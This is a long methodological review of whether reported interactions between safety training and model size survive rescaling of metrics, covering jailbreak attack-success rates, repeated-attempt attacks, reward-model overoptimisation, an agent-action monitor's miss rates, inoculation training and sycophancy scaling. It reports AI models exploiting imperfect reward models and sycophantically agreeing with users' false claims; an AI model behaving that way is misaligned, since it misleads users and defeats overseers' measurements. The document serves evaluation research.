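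More recent work has looked for jumps in continuous scores and found some. *Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence* (2026) predicts that an ability that appears suddenly under exact match will improve gradually under a continuous score, and treats a jump in the continuous score as evidence against its explanation. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports simultaneous jumps in several continuous measures. *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (2026) compared the log-likelihoods of grammatical sentences with those of ungrammatical counterparts, and found that for most points of grammar the gap generally widened over the same stretch of training in which accuracy rose.

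Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, showed that luck in training also matters. They made 80 copies of a model with half a billion parameters, reset the last layers of each to random values and retrained them all on the same data. On a multiple-choice exam, some copies scored near zero because they never learned the answer format, while others reached 25% (chance level) or more. All copies of a model three times the size reached about 25% or better. A plot with one training run per size could therefore show either a jump or a smooth rise, depending on luck. The copies of the smaller model also fell into two clusters when Zhao and colleagues scored them by loss.

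A November 2026 review, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported cases of emergence but not all. It adds that it is still unclear which changes in behaviour reflect a change in the model's internal mechanisms.

### From two metrics to every metric

Continuous scores avoid the artefacts of a cutoff, but the distances between their values may not be a meaningful measure of jumps, a limitation researchers rarely discuss. If scores rise at every step in model size, some monotone transformation makes all the steps equal, however sharp the jump looks in log-likelihood. A transformation that shrinks the gap between Zhao and colleagues' two clusters could likewise merge them into one. Only a reversal or a truly flat stretch remains under every monotone transformation, and a flat stretch is as hard to establish as any other tie.

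Re-scoring a set of results on a second metric is therefore a much weaker test than considering all monotone transformations. For interactions, though, if two monotone metrics give opposite signs, that alone proves the interaction is removable, because some weighted average of the two keeps the rates in order and makes the interaction zero. In the invented case from the first section (60% to 30% in the small model, 20% to 6% in the large one), the small model gains more by 0.16 when the rates are fractions, and the large model gains more by 0.51 when they are logarithms. The interaction is zero on a metric that weights fractions at 76% and logarithms at 24%.

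Agreement between metrics proves much less. The small model's gain is the larger one whether the rates are left as fractions or squared, so a researcher who tried only those two might think the result is robust.

The argument about weighted averages holds only if both metrics are transformations of the same score, and re-scoring outputs often breaks that condition. Suppose one model gets every token right in half of its five-token answers and every token wrong in the other half, while another model gets one token wrong in every answer. The first model has higher exact-match accuracy (50% against 0%) but more wrong tokens per answer on average (2.5 against 1). A study of safety training that reports two scores that can rank models differently should run direction checks on each score separately.

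### The objection from meaningful units

A critic could accept the mathematics and still think that removability is the wrong concern, because some metrics have meaningful units. People compare savings in dollars even when comparing the logarithms of the prices would give a different result. In the invented case, training prevents 30 harmful answers per hundred attacks on the small model and 14 on the large one, and switching to a metric that makes the two effects equal doesn't change those numbers.

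Epidemiologists have argued about this for decades, because they can measure the effect of a treatment or hazard as a difference between risks or as a ratio. VanderWeele and Knol (2014), in *A Tutorial on Interaction*, imagine a drug that raises the chance of a cure from 2% to 5% in people with one genotype and from 4% to 9% in people with another. The ratio is larger in the first group (2.5 against 2.25), but a doctor with only 100 doses would cure three extra people by treating the first group and five by treating the second. The difference is therefore the right measure for deciding who should get the drug.

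They find the same conflict in real data on lung cancer. Asbestos exposure raised the risk from 0.11% to 0.67% among non-smokers and from 0.95% to 4.5% among smokers. The risk rose about sixfold for non-smokers and less than fivefold for smokers. But the increase in percentage points was over six times as large for smokers, so removing asbestos from their homes first would save more lives.

Such conflicts are unavoidable when both factors have an effect. Let r be the risk with neither factor, s and t the risks with one factor each, and u the risk with both. If the effects add up as differences, u = s + t − r. If they also multiply as ratios, ru = st. But substituting the first equation into the second gives

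st − ru = (s − r)(t − r),

which is zero only if one factor does nothing. As VanderWeele and Knol conclude, two factors that both affect an outcome must interact on some metric, so a bare report of an interaction says little more than that both have an effect. If safety training and model size both change attack success, equal reductions in percentage points rule out equal proportional cuts, and the reverse.

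The objection holds for decisions about harm, provided the unit is the right one. Percentage points measure harmful answers per attack, so a developer also needs to know the number of attacks. If the large model in the invented case faced three times as many attacks as the small one, training it would prevent 42 harmful answers for every 30 prevented in the small model, and the large model would become the priority.

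### When one success is enough

For some threats, the right unit is the probability of at least one harmful answer, not the expected number, because a person who wants one set of dangerous instructions needs only one success and can keep trying. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, at least one of k attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. The table shows how cutting p from 1% to 0.1% changes this probability.

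| Attempts | At least one success, 1% per attempt | At least one success, 0.1% per attempt | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.1% | 0.9 points |
| 100 | 63% | 9.5% | 54 points |
| 10,000 | Over 99.99% | 99.995% | Under 0.01 points |

This training greatly reduces the chance that someone with 100 attempts gets at least one harmful answer, but it barely changes that chance for someone with 10,000. It still lowers the expected number of harmful answers in 10,000 attempts from 100 to 10, which matters if each answer does separate damage, as with fraudulent messages sent to different people.

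Now suppose training lowers the rate in another model from 11% to 10.1%. The per-attempt rate falls by 0.9 percentage points in both models, so there is no interaction on that scale. But at least one of 100 attempts would almost certainly succeed against the second model before and after training, so only the first gains any real protection against repeated attempts.

The formula applies to a single request, and success rates differ between requests. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) examined repeated attacks on several commercial and open models with 159 harmful requests in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* For each request, the chance that every attempt would fail shrank exponentially with the number of attempts, as the formula predicts. The chance of at least one success, averaged over requests, usually approached 100% much more slowly, because a few requests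 had extremely low success rates per attempt. For instance, if the success rates per attempt were spread evenly between 0% and 100%, a fraction 1/(k + 1) of the requests would still be unanswered after k attempts.

An average success rate of 1% per attempt therefore need not become 63% after 100 attempts. If attacks on a model succeed half the time on 2% of requests and never on the rest, the average is also 1%, but 100 attempts raise it only to 2%. Compared with that model, a second model with a uniform rate of 0.1% has a tenth of the success rate on a single attempt but almost five times the rate after 100. Changing the number of attempts reverses the models' ranking, which no monotone transformation of their average rates could do.

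The choice of unit depends on the threat. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend that, before measuring anything, researchers specify a threat model that states what counts as success, which harmful goals attackers have, and what resources and constraints they work with. For comparisons of safety training across model sizes, the threat model should also state the number of attempts.

### What the success score counts

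The argument from meaningful units also assumes that each recorded success is a harmful answer. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 papers that tested models with adversarial requests. Of these, 66 reported an attack success rate, but only 5 developed their own definition of harm and 23 gave none. Many of the others adopted a definition from earlier work or left an automated evaluator to decide what was harmful.

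Wan and colleagues scored the same model outputs with eight evaluators from those papers. Some evaluators count any reply that isn't a refusal as a success, while others require an answer that fulfills the request. On 1,040 replies from two Llama models under one type of attack, the reported success rate for a single model ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%, depending on the evaluator. A human annotator found success rates of 4.2% for the older model and 5.0% for the newer one, a difference that chance could easily explain.

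One classifier made the older model look more vulnerable (4.4%, against 1.9% for the newer one), largely because it missed misinformation written by the newer model. A moderation tool made the newer model look more vulnerable (7.7%, against 3.5% for the older one), mostly because it flagged refusals that mentioned bombs or other weapons. Only the second difference remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. One person assigned the human labels, so they aren't ground truth either, but a refusal that mentions a bomb is plainly not a successful attack.

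The cutoff also mattered. One AI judge rated replies from 1 to 5. The success rate was 4.6% when ratings of 3 or more counted as successes, and 1.3% when only ratings of 5 did.

A drop of ten percentage points in attack success might therefore mean that, per hundred attacks, the model gives ten fewer dangerous answers, or that it gives ten polite refusals where it used to give useless replies. The expected-harm argument holds only if the responses the evaluator counts as successes correspond to the harm in question. If that harm also varies in severity, the number of successes measures only part of it.

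### Consequences and mechanisms

The case for meaningful units supports claims about consequences, such as "Against attackers who try once, this training prevents more harmful answers per thousand attacks on the small model than on the large one." The unit is explicit, and the data can show that the claim is true even though another metric would remove the interaction. A claim about attackers who try 100 times may favour the large model without contradicting the first.

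The claim that safety training changes the disposition to refuse less in larger models than in smaller ones is about mechanism, so the usefulness of percentage points for policy doesn't justify relying on them here. *Strengthening the Reporting of Observational Studies in Epidemiology (STROBE)* (2007), a guide for epidemiologists, notes that neither the additive nor the multiplicative model of disease risk points to a particular biological mechanism. The asbestos figures show whose exposure to remove first, but not how smoke and asbestos act together in the lung.

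Much of the emergence dispute comes from mixing these claims. Wei defends exact match on the basis of practical consequences, since a person doing arithmetic needs the whole answer to be right. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo deny that the jump is evidence of a fundamental change in the model. Both can be correct for four-digit addition, because the model becomes useful quite suddenly while its accuracy on each digit improves gradually.

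Reversals matter for both kinds of claim. VanderWeele and Knol single out treatments that help one group and harm another, because a doctor with unlimited doses would still need to know whom not to treat. If safety training lowered attack success in small models and raised it in large ones, a developer would have the same reason to care. The reversal would also be evidence that training has opposite effects on the underlying disposition, because no change of metric removes a reversal.

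## Experiments that compare trained and untrained models at several sizes: refusal, harmlessness and capability cost

Running both direction checks on real data requires scores for the same models with and without safety training, at two or more sizes. Three experiments from 2022 provide these scores, and several of the best-known claims about safety training and model size are based on them. The models in those experiments are now outdated, but two experiments from 2026 allow the same checks on recent open models.

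### Attacks on models of three sizes

Ganguli and colleagues had 324 crowdworkers try to get harmful replies from models with 2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters, without telling the workers which model they were using. The workers attacked four types of model: plain language models, models prompted with 14 examples of good behaviour, rejection-sampling models, which generate 16 replies and show only the two least harmful, and RLHF models. RLHF training started from the prompted models, so the prompted models are the untrained counterparts of the RLHF models.

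In the experiment, attackers rated their own success from 0 to 4, and a preference model (a reward model trained on workers' choices between replies) scored each reply for harmlessness. Each conversation took the score of its least harmless reply. On this score, the RLHF models became harder to attack as they grew, while the other three types showed a flat trend. On the attackers' ratings, no type showed a clear trend with size.

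On the harmlessness score, RLHF made replies less harmful on average, and Ganguli and colleagues report no size at which it did the opposite. Whether some metric makes RLHF equally effective at every size therefore depends on how harmfulness changes with size in the prompted models. If larger prompted models are even slightly safer, size works in the same direction with and without RLHF, and such a metric exists. If they are exactly as harmful as smaller ones, or slightly more harmful, no such metric exists. In earlier work, the same team had usually found larger models more toxic, which would favour a real interaction between size and RLHF, but this experiment did not reproduce that trend.

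The prompted models showed no visible trend with size, but the data could miss a small one. The workers made 2,044 attacks on the smallest prompted model and 17,739 on the largest. If the attacks were independent and the scores about equally spread at both sizes, the standard error of the difference between the two averages would be about 2.3% of the scores' standard deviation, so a true difference of up to about 5% of a standard deviation could easily go undetected. The real uncertainty is probably larger, because about 50 workers made 80% of all the attacks. Ganguli and colleagues also fitted a statistical model that allowed for differences between workers, and their main results held. That makes the RLHF trend more credible, but it doesn't rule out a small trend in the prompted models.

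A bigger worry is that RLHF trains a model to earn high scores from the same kind of preference model that produced these scores. The trend could mean that larger RLHF models are safer, or only that they are better at earning the score. The attackers' ratings don't have this problem and showed no trend, but they are noisy. When reviewers rated 1,000 of the conversations again, agreement was only 0.32 on Fleiss's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The two metrics are correlated but can rank conversations differently, so their disagreement doesn't prove that the interaction is removable.

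In this experiment, each RLHF model learned from a preference model with the same number of parameters, so the preference model was much larger for the 52-billion-parameter model than for the 2.7-billion-parameter one. Some or all of the trend may come from the size of the preference model.

### What a gain in reward means

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) varied the sizes of the language model and the reward model separately. The study replaced human judges with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters, trained other reward models, mostly much smaller, to imitate its choices, and then optimised language models against these reward models. When the language model was kept at 1.2 billion parameters, larger reward models generally led to better gold scores. A size trend like the one in Ganguli's experiment could therefore arise even if the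 language model's size made no difference.

They then compared language models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, using a 12-million-parameter reward model for both. The rewards concerned following instructions in general, not safety. In both models, the gold score rose and then fell, because too much optimisation against an imperfect imitation of the gold score favours responses that exploit the imitation's errors. The larger model's gold score rose less from start to peak. Gao and colleagues conclude that larger models benefit less from this kind of optimisation.

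The conclusion that the smaller model gains more from optimisation depends on the metric. Optimisation raised the gold score to a peak at both sizes, and the larger model performed better overall, so rescaling the score can remove the difference in gains. Suppose the average score rises from 0 to 1 in the small model and from 0.5 to 1.3 in the large one. The small model gains more points (1.0 against 0.8). But if a point is one unit of log-odds, the large model gains more in odds. The odds that people prefer the model's reply to one scoring 0 rise from 1 to 2.7 for the small model and from 1.6 to 3.7 for the large one.

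The spacing of the gold scores is even more arbitrary than usual in this experiment. When Gao and colleagues generated training data, they always marked the reply with the higher gold score as preferred, however small the gap. Any transformation that kept the gold scores in the same order would have produced the same labels. It would also have led to the same picks in best-of-n sampling, where the language model writes n replies and the reward model picks one, and would have changed only the reported averages. Gao and colleagues rescaled the reported gold scores to have a variance of 1, so a "point" is one standard deviation of the scores and has no fixed meaning in terms of human preferences.

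They also plotted a version of one graph in which both models start at zero. This makes the gains easy to compare by eye, but it subtracts a different number from each model's scores, so the graph no longer shows which model was better before training. The direction check on size requires that information.

Another of their findings is much safer. The gold score peaked at almost the same amount of optimisation in both models. Gao and colleagues measured that amount by d, the square root of the KL divergence, which expresses how far the distribution of the model's replies has moved from where it started. Their fitted curves for the gold score are

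R(d) = d(α − βd) for best-of-n sampling, and
R(d) = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning,

where α and β are constants that depend on, among other things, the size of the reward model. Setting the slopes to zero puts the peaks at d = α/(2β) and at log d = α/β − 1. A monotone transformation of the average score changes the height of a peak but can't move it to another value of d. So "both sizes peak at the same point" survives where "the larger model gains less" does not. (Transforming every reply's score before averaging could still move a peak.)

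The same distinction applies to the word "overoptimisation". Gao and colleagues measure it partly by the gap between the imitation's score and the gold score, a gap that was almost the same at both sizes. Comparing gaps requires distances to be meaningful on both sets of scores. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines overoptimisation as the regime in which raising the imitation's score strictly lowers the true one, a definition that depends only on the order of the scores.

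How well a formula fits also doesn't show which metric is right. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied models trained directly on preferences, without a separate reward model, and measured how often GPT-4 preferred their replies. The reinforcement-learning formula that Gao and colleagues had fitted to gold scores also fitted these win rates well, as did a quadratic in d. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a win rate is a curved function of reward, so the formula can't be exactly right for both, though it is close enough for either over the range that researchers observe.

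### A capability cost that turns into a gain

The clearest candidate for a nonremovable interaction is the effect of training on a model's other abilities. Bai and colleagues compared models before and after RLHF on seven tests of knowledge, reasoning and reading, with and without worked examples in the prompt. Without examples, RLHF lowered average accuracy in the small models and raised it in the models of 13 and 52 billion parameters. They called the losses "alignment taxes" and the gains "alignment bonuses", and warned that extrapolating from small models alone could be misleading.

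One such reversal is enough, whichever way the effect changes with size. But this one is in an average over seven tests, and an average can change sign when its parts are weighted differently. Six gains of 1 point and one loss of 4 points average to a gain of 0.3 points, but if the loss counts as 7 points, the average is a loss. Even a correction for guessing changes the weights, because it multiplies every change on a four-option test by 4/3 but does not alter changes on TriviaQA, a quiz without answer options.

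Bai and colleagues say that the two largest models improved on every test except TriviaQA, and that small models lost accuracy on a wide variety of tests. On any of the other six tests where a small model lost accuracy, training therefore lowered accuracy in that model and raised it in the two largest, and no rescaling of that test's accuracy can remove this interaction between training and size. On TriviaQA, there is no sign that the direction of the effect changes with size.

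The result is weaker when the prompt includes worked examples. Bai and colleagues summarise the large models' performance in this setting as the same as before training. If small models lose accuracy and large ones neither lose nor gain, the interaction is borderline, and it holds across metrics only if the large models' accuracy is exactly unchanged.

The contrast between the two kinds of prompt may also help explain the gain. Worked examples show a model what form an answer should take. Without them, a model can lose marks by misunderstanding the task, and RLHF may help mainly with that. Bai and colleagues similarly explain why RLHF improved the programming of models already trained on code, presumably by making them better at following instructions. A change of metric can't remove the reversal in accuracy, but accuracy depends on both knowledge and instruction-following, and RLHF could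 reduce every model's knowledge somewhat while improving the large ones' understanding of the question. The training also aimed at both helpfulness and harmlessness, so nobody can tell from these scores how much the safety part alone would reduce capability.

A reversal between two models may also have nothing to do with size. *Refuse without Refusal* fine-tuned recent base models from several developers and tested their general knowledge on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam. For Llama-3.1-8B, training on written reasons instead of refusal statements lowered the score from 50.7% to 46.5%. For Mistral-7B, the same switch raised it from 43.6% to 50.9%. That interaction is nonremovable, yet the models are nearly the same size. The difference may come from how the developers trained them, or from luck during fine-tuning. If one model had been ten times larger, we might have credited size. Bai's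 result is stronger evidence for an effect of size because all seven models came from one developer, and the small ones lost accuracy while the two largest gained it, a more orderly pattern than we would expect from luck.

The same paper reports that experiments with other model sizes confirmed its main trend, that training on reasons alone reduces over-refusal. This shows that the better method stays better as size changes, but not whether its advantage grows or shrinks.

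### A monitor trained at two sizes

In *STEPSAFE*, Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained a monitor model that reads each action an AI agent proposes and lets the agent continue, asks a question or stops it. They trained two Qwen3 models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, on the same data with the same settings, and tested them on 4,033 recorded agent runs. "Attack success" here is the share of unsafe runs that the monitor failed to stop in time. Utility is the share of safe runs that it never flagged. The combined score J is the share of unsafe runs flagged plus utility minus 1, so a monitor that flags at random gets 0. All scores are multiplied by 100.

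| Metric | 4B, untrained → trained | 8B, untrained → trained | Larger gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success (lower is better) | 33.3 → 27.6 | 22.7 → 21.7 | 4B, by 4.7 |
| Utility | 64.1 → 80.0 | 63.6 → 74.8 | 4B, by 4.7 |
| Combined score J | 28.5 → 53.0 | 35.9 → 54.4 | 4B, by 6.0 |

The smaller model gains more in every row. Training also changes the score in the same direction at both sizes, and size changes it in the same direction with and without training, so taken at face value, all three interactions are removable.

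Training lowered attack success from 33.3% to 27.6% for the smaller monitor and from 22.7% to 21.7% for the larger one. A metric would have to be rather odd to make these two drops equal and so remove the interaction between training and size. Log-odds don't make them equal (the reductions are 0.27 and 0.06), and neither does the number of unsafe runs per failure, which rises by 0.6 for the smaller monitor and 0.2 for the larger. A reader who trusts only familiar metrics might therefore accept that training did more for the smaller monitor.

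The 4-billion-parameter monitor's large advantage in attack success came from its particular trade-off between missing attacks and raising false alarms, and changing a single training setting removed it. Gu and colleagues retrained the monitor with a slightly higher reward (1.25 instead of 1) for correctly letting a harmless step continue. Its utility rose to 84.3 and its attack success rate to 32.4, only 0.9 below the untrained model's. The 8-billion-parameter monitor, trained with the original setting, improved by 1.0.

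Chance also affects these comparisons. Across three training runs of the smaller monitor, the standard deviation was 0.6 for attack success and 0.8 for both utility and J. The larger monitor's improvement of 1.0 in attack success is less than twice the standard deviation, and the choice of test runs adds more uncertainty. After training, the two models' J scores differ by 1.4. If the larger monitor varies as much between runs as the smaller one, the standard error of that difference is about 1.1, so the trained models could be equal, or the smaller could be better. If the smaller were better, it would have started behind and finished ahead, so its gain would be greater on every metric. The utility comparison is just as uncertain before training, when the models differ by only 0.5.

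The combined score J gives the missed attack rate and the false alarm rate equal weight, but false alarms may matter more to a developer whose agents mostly do harmless work. Utility minus attack success tracks J closely across monitors. If utility counts twice in that score, the untrained models score 94.9 (4B) and 104.5 (8B), and the trained ones 132.4 and 127.9. The smaller model then scores lower than the larger one before training but higher after it, so the interaction is nonremovable. Any weight on utility between about 1.14 and 21 produces the same reversal. Changing the weights isn't a monotone transformation of J, because it can change which monitor ranks higher. A researcher therefore has to justify how the measures are combined before asking whether an interaction in the combined score survives rescaling.

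### Settings tuned at one size

Every comparison so far assumes that each model got a fair version of the training. O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, show how badly that assumption can fail. They wanted models to learn useful habits from flawed training data without learning the harmful ones. Between pretraining and the later stages, they trained a model on invented documents about AI systems that misbehave only in a special mode marked by an invented word. They then fine-tuned it on dangerous medical, financial and sporting advice with that word in the instructions, and tested it without the word.

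The method worked fairly well in NVIDIA's 120-billion-parameter Nemotron model. The rate of dangerous advice was 21%, compared with 49% in a model without the special documents, and the rate of misbehaviour on other kinds of test was 17%, compared with 41%. The method was not consistently effective in the 30-billion-parameter model. In the 550-billion-parameter model, it clearly reduced misbehaviour on the other tests but did not notably reduce dangerous advice.

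An effect that appears at the middle size but not at the smaller or larger one would be hard to explain by the choice of metric. The pattern is borderline for dangerous advice, but if the effect really is zero at 30 and 550 billion parameters, no metric can make it equal to the effect at 120 billion. However, O'Brien and colleagues chose the amount and type of documents for the 120-billion-parameter model and then used the same configuration at the other sizes. They conclude that size is probably not the main reason for the differences.

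The amount of data alone could produce such a pattern. O'Brien and colleagues tried nine amounts at 120 billion parameters, from 10 million to 1.8 billion tokens. The smallest had little effect, 300 million tokens worked best, and with 1.8 billion the rate of dangerous advice rose back to 38%. If the best amount differs between sizes, a study that gives every model 300 million tokens compares one model that got its best amount with others that got too little or too much.

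In a made-up example, three models start with misbehaviour rates of 48%, 50% and 46%, from smallest to largest. The right amounts of data for them are 100, 300 and 900 million tokens. Each model improves by 30 points with the right amount, but by only 10 with three times that amount or a third of it. If a researcher gives all three models 300 million tokens, their rates fall to 38%, 20% and 36%. The middle model started worst and finished best, so its greater improvement is nonremovable. Yet all three models would have improved by 30 points if each had received the right amount for its size.

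The mathematics of removable interactions does not guard against this. The direction checks establish that no re-expression of these scores makes the effects equal, but they assume that the scores measure the right thing. Which size responds best to settings chosen for the middle one is a different question from which size responds best to the method. A nonremovable interaction can therefore be real for one recipe and still provide little evidence about size.

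The remedy is to tune at every size, with the same number of attempts, and then retrain with the chosen settings so that a lucky run isn't mistaken for a better setting. If a single rate decides which setting is best, the choice doesn't depend on the metric. Retraining is worthwhile because results can vary between runs. When O'Brien and colleagues retrained the 120-billion-parameter model on a fresh set of 300 million tokens, its rate of dangerous advice was 26% instead of 21%. Their published error bars describe variation between five versions of the fine-tuning data, so they may not capture this kind of difference. The obvious obstacle is compute, since one complete run at 120 billion parameters took about 690 GPU-hours, and the 550-billion-parameter model would presumably need far more. A partial check that takes less compute is to train on a few different amounts of data at each size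 and see whether the ranking of sizes changes.

Tuning could also affect the results of the other experiments. Gu and colleagues gave both monitors the same settings and ran most of their comparisons of training methods on the smaller one. This may have favoured the smaller monitor. Gao and colleagues mostly used default settings and caution that other settings might produce different trends. A single RLHF recipe could be too aggressive for Bai's small models but suit the large ones. If so, a gentler recipe might reduce or eliminate the alignment tax.

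### Verdicts

The verdicts below take the reported directions at face value.

| Experiment and metric | Direction of training at each size | Direction of size, untrained and trained | Verdict | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ganguli and colleagues, harmlessness score | RLHF helps; no reversal reported | Flat untrained; safer with size after RLHF | Borderline | "Flat" may not be zero; preference model grew too |
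| Gao and colleagues, gold reward from start to peak | Rises at 1.2B and 6B | Larger model better in both | Removable | Spacing of scores is arbitrary |
| Bai and colleagues, accuracy without worked examples | Falls in small models, rises at 13B and 52B | Not needed, since training reverses | Nonremovable on tests that show the switch; TriviaQA excepted | One recipe at all sizes may not suit the small ones |
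| Bai and colleagues, accuracy with worked examples | Falls in small models, unchanged at 13B and 52B | Cannot settle the verdict unless it reverses | Borderline | "Unchanged" may not be zero |
| Gu and colleagues, attack success | Falls at 4B and 8B | Larger model lower in both | Removable | One reward setting erases the 4B advantage |
| Gu and colleagues, utility | Rises at 4B and 8B | Larger model lower in both | Removable | Untrained models differ by only 0.5 |
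| Gu and colleagues, combined score J | Rises at 4B and 8B | Larger model higher in both | Removable | Trained models nearly tied; weights are a choice |
| O'Brien and colleagues, dangerous advice | Falls at 120B; no consistent effect at 30B or notable one at 550B | 120B lowest after training | Borderline | Settings tuned only at 120B |

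## Size comparisons of sycophancy and truthfulness

Researchers have made four claims about sycophancy: that larger models are more sycophantic, that training makes models more sycophantic, that sycophancy rises faster with size in trained models, and that it appears suddenly at some size. The first two concern only the order of the rates, so they remain true under every monotone transformation. The third and fourth compare one increase with another and usually depend on the metric.

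*Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (Perez and colleagues, 2022) reported the first large measurement of sycophancy, which rose with model size. Each question began with an invented biography of the user that revealed a view on politics, philosophy or language-processing research. According to *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026), Perez and colleagues tested seven sizes of one Anthropic model family, from 810 million to 52 billion parameters, at six stages of RLHF.

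Later papers describe the effect of RLHF in that experiment differently. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023) write in *Simple Synthetic Data Reduces Sycophancy in Large Language Models* that RLHF did not reduce sycophancy and sometimes increased it. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) write in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* that it neither added nor removed sycophancy. If RLHF changed nothing at any model size, its effect is zero on every metric, and this is one of the few findings of "no interaction" that no rescaling can undo. If it raised sycophancy at some sizes and had no effect at others, the interaction is borderline.

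### The PaLM experiment

Wei, Huang and colleagues gave the same three tests to Google's PaLM models, which have 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters. (Jerry Wei led this study, not the Jason Wei of the emergence dispute.) The team also tested the models after instruction tuning, which trains a model to carry out tasks phrased as instructions. Instruction tuning isn't meant to affect sycophancy, so any effect is a side effect.

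The sycophancy rate rose by 19.8 percentage points from 8 to 62 billion parameters and by another 10.0 points from 62 to 540 billion. When the researchers removed the biographies, the models had no strong preference for the answers the user would have liked, so the high rates aren't explained by the models sharing the users' opinions. Instruction tuning raised the rate at every size, by 26.0 points in the smallest model, and larger models were more sycophantic with and without it. Because size and instruction tuning each raise the rate regardless of the other, rescaling the rate could remove any interaction between them.

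A ceiling could easily produce such an interaction. Suppose the untrained 8-billion-parameter model matched the user 50% of the time, as it would by guessing, and instruction tuning raised this to 76%, a gain of 26 points. The untrained 540-billion-parameter model would have started at 79.8%, so tuning could add at most 20.2 points and would seem to do less in the larger model, regardless of its effect inside the model. On log-odds, a rise from 79.8% to only 92.6% would equal the rise from 50% to 76%. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar problem in newer models. GPT-4.1 gave in to pressure less often than o3 (13.0% against 18.0%), but it was already so inclined to accept statements as true that it had little room to agree more often.

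The apparent slowdown with size, from 19.8 points to 10.0, also depends on how the measurement scale is spaced. The table shows how the two changes compare in log-odds under four assumed starting rates.

| Assumed rate at 8B | Implied rates at 62B and 540B | Rise in log-odds, 8B to 62B | Rise in log-odds, 62B to 540B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 69.8%, 79.8% | 0.84 | 0.54 |
| 60% | 79.8%, 89.8% | 0.97 | 0.80 |
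| 65% | 84.8%, 94.8% | 1.10 | 1.18 |
| 70% | 89.8%, 99.8% | 1.33 | 4.04 |

On the log-odds scale, the slowdown remains but is milder if the smallest model started below about 64%, and it becomes a speed-up if that model started above 64%. For any starting rate, some other monotone transformation makes the two steps equal.

Claims that a trend slows down or changes suddenly also depend on how one measures model size. Each step in this experiment multiplied the number of parameters by about eight, so the steps are nearly equal on a logarithmic axis. The first step raised sycophancy by 0.37 points per billion parameters added, and the second raised it by 0.02. The direction checks avoid this problem because they depend only on which model is larger.

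Sycophancy doesn't rise with size in every model family. In Canale's measurements of untrained Qwen2.5 models, agreement with the user rises with size from 61% to 96%. But Yao and colleagues cite a 2023 blog post by nostalgebraist, who reran the language-processing questions on OpenAI's pretrained models and found little or no sycophancy. Changing the metric wouldn't reconcile these results, because one set of rates rises and the other stays nearly flat.

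More recent evidence supports the claim that training raises sycophancy, at least for one kind of training. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) found that a model became more sycophantic as it trained on more pairs of better and worse replies, although it needed at least 75,000 examples to become as sycophantic as the fully trained model.

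### Corrective training at each size

Wei, Huang and colleagues then tried to remove the sycophancy through training. Each example paired a claim that is plainly true or false, such as that "this movie is great" expresses positive sentiment, with a user who agreed or disagreed at random. The right answer depended only on the claim. Before training each model, they discarded the claims it got wrong when the prompt left out the user's opinion. They reasoned that a model can't learn to put truth above the user's view on claims it can't classify correctly.

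On the opinion questions, this training lowered sycophancy at every size. The rate fell by 8.8 points in the 8-billion-parameter model, by 4.7 in the 62-billion one, and by an amount between those two in the 540-billion one. It fell by 10.0 points in a second 62-billion-parameter model with more pretraining. The drops in the two 62-billion-parameter models therefore differed more than those in any two of the three main models, so there is little reason to attribute the differences to size.

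The researchers also showed the models 2,500 absurd sums, such as 1 + 1 = 956446. In some prompts, a user claiming to be a mathematics professor agreed with the sum. Before corrective training, every model tended to agree with this user. Afterwards, the larger models rejected nearly all the sums, but the smallest always accepted them.

At face value, this interaction is nonremovable if the smallest model rejected even a few of the professor's sums before training, and borderline if it rejected none.

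But the smallest model may not have become more sycophantic. If it agreed with the sums whether or not a professor endorsed them, as "always" suggests, the user's opinion no longer affected its answers. A researcher who measured sycophancy by that effect would conclude that the training had worked perfectly. Wei, Huang and colleagues suspect that the model was too small to judge the training claims. Its accuracy on them was close to guessing, so discarding the claims it got wrong left many it had guessed right. The researchers also didn't test correct sums, so a larger model that had learned to reject every sum would have scored as well as one that had learned to ignore the professor.

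### Tests in which larger models resist more

PaLM is an older model, and most later studies that put pressure on models find that larger ones hold out better. *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (Hong, Byun and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 models in five-turn conversations. In one setting, the model had to defend an assigned side of a debate while the user kept disagreeing. In the others, the user asked questions based on a stereotype or a false premise and kept insisting on it. GPT-4o judged every reply. In the debates, the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 model with 72 billion parameters held its side for an average of 4.90 turns, compared with 0.83 for the 7-billion-parameter version.

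The study also includes pretrained models, so both direction checks are possible. In the table, higher numbers mean more resistance, and each entry gives the pretrained model's score followed by the instruction-tuned model's. For the debates, Hong and colleagues compared these models only on the share that kept their side after the first objection, because pretrained models tended to repeat one reply for the rest of the conversation.

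| Qwen2.5 models | 7B | 14B | 72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stereotypes: turns resisted | 1.33 → 0.72 | 1.41 → 1.14 | 1.77 → 1.32 |
| False premises: turns resisted | 1.65 → 1.93 | 2.12 → 2.31 | 2.15 → 2.35 |
| Debates: side kept after one objection | 71.4% → 14.5% | 100% → 97.9% | 89.1% → 100% |

Training lowers resistance at every model size in the first row and raises it at every size in the second. Larger models resist more throughout both rows, so those interactions are removable, though re-spacing the turns before averaging them could still change one of these orderings. In the debates, training lowers the rate at 7 billion parameters and raises it at 72 billion, so that interaction is nonremovable.

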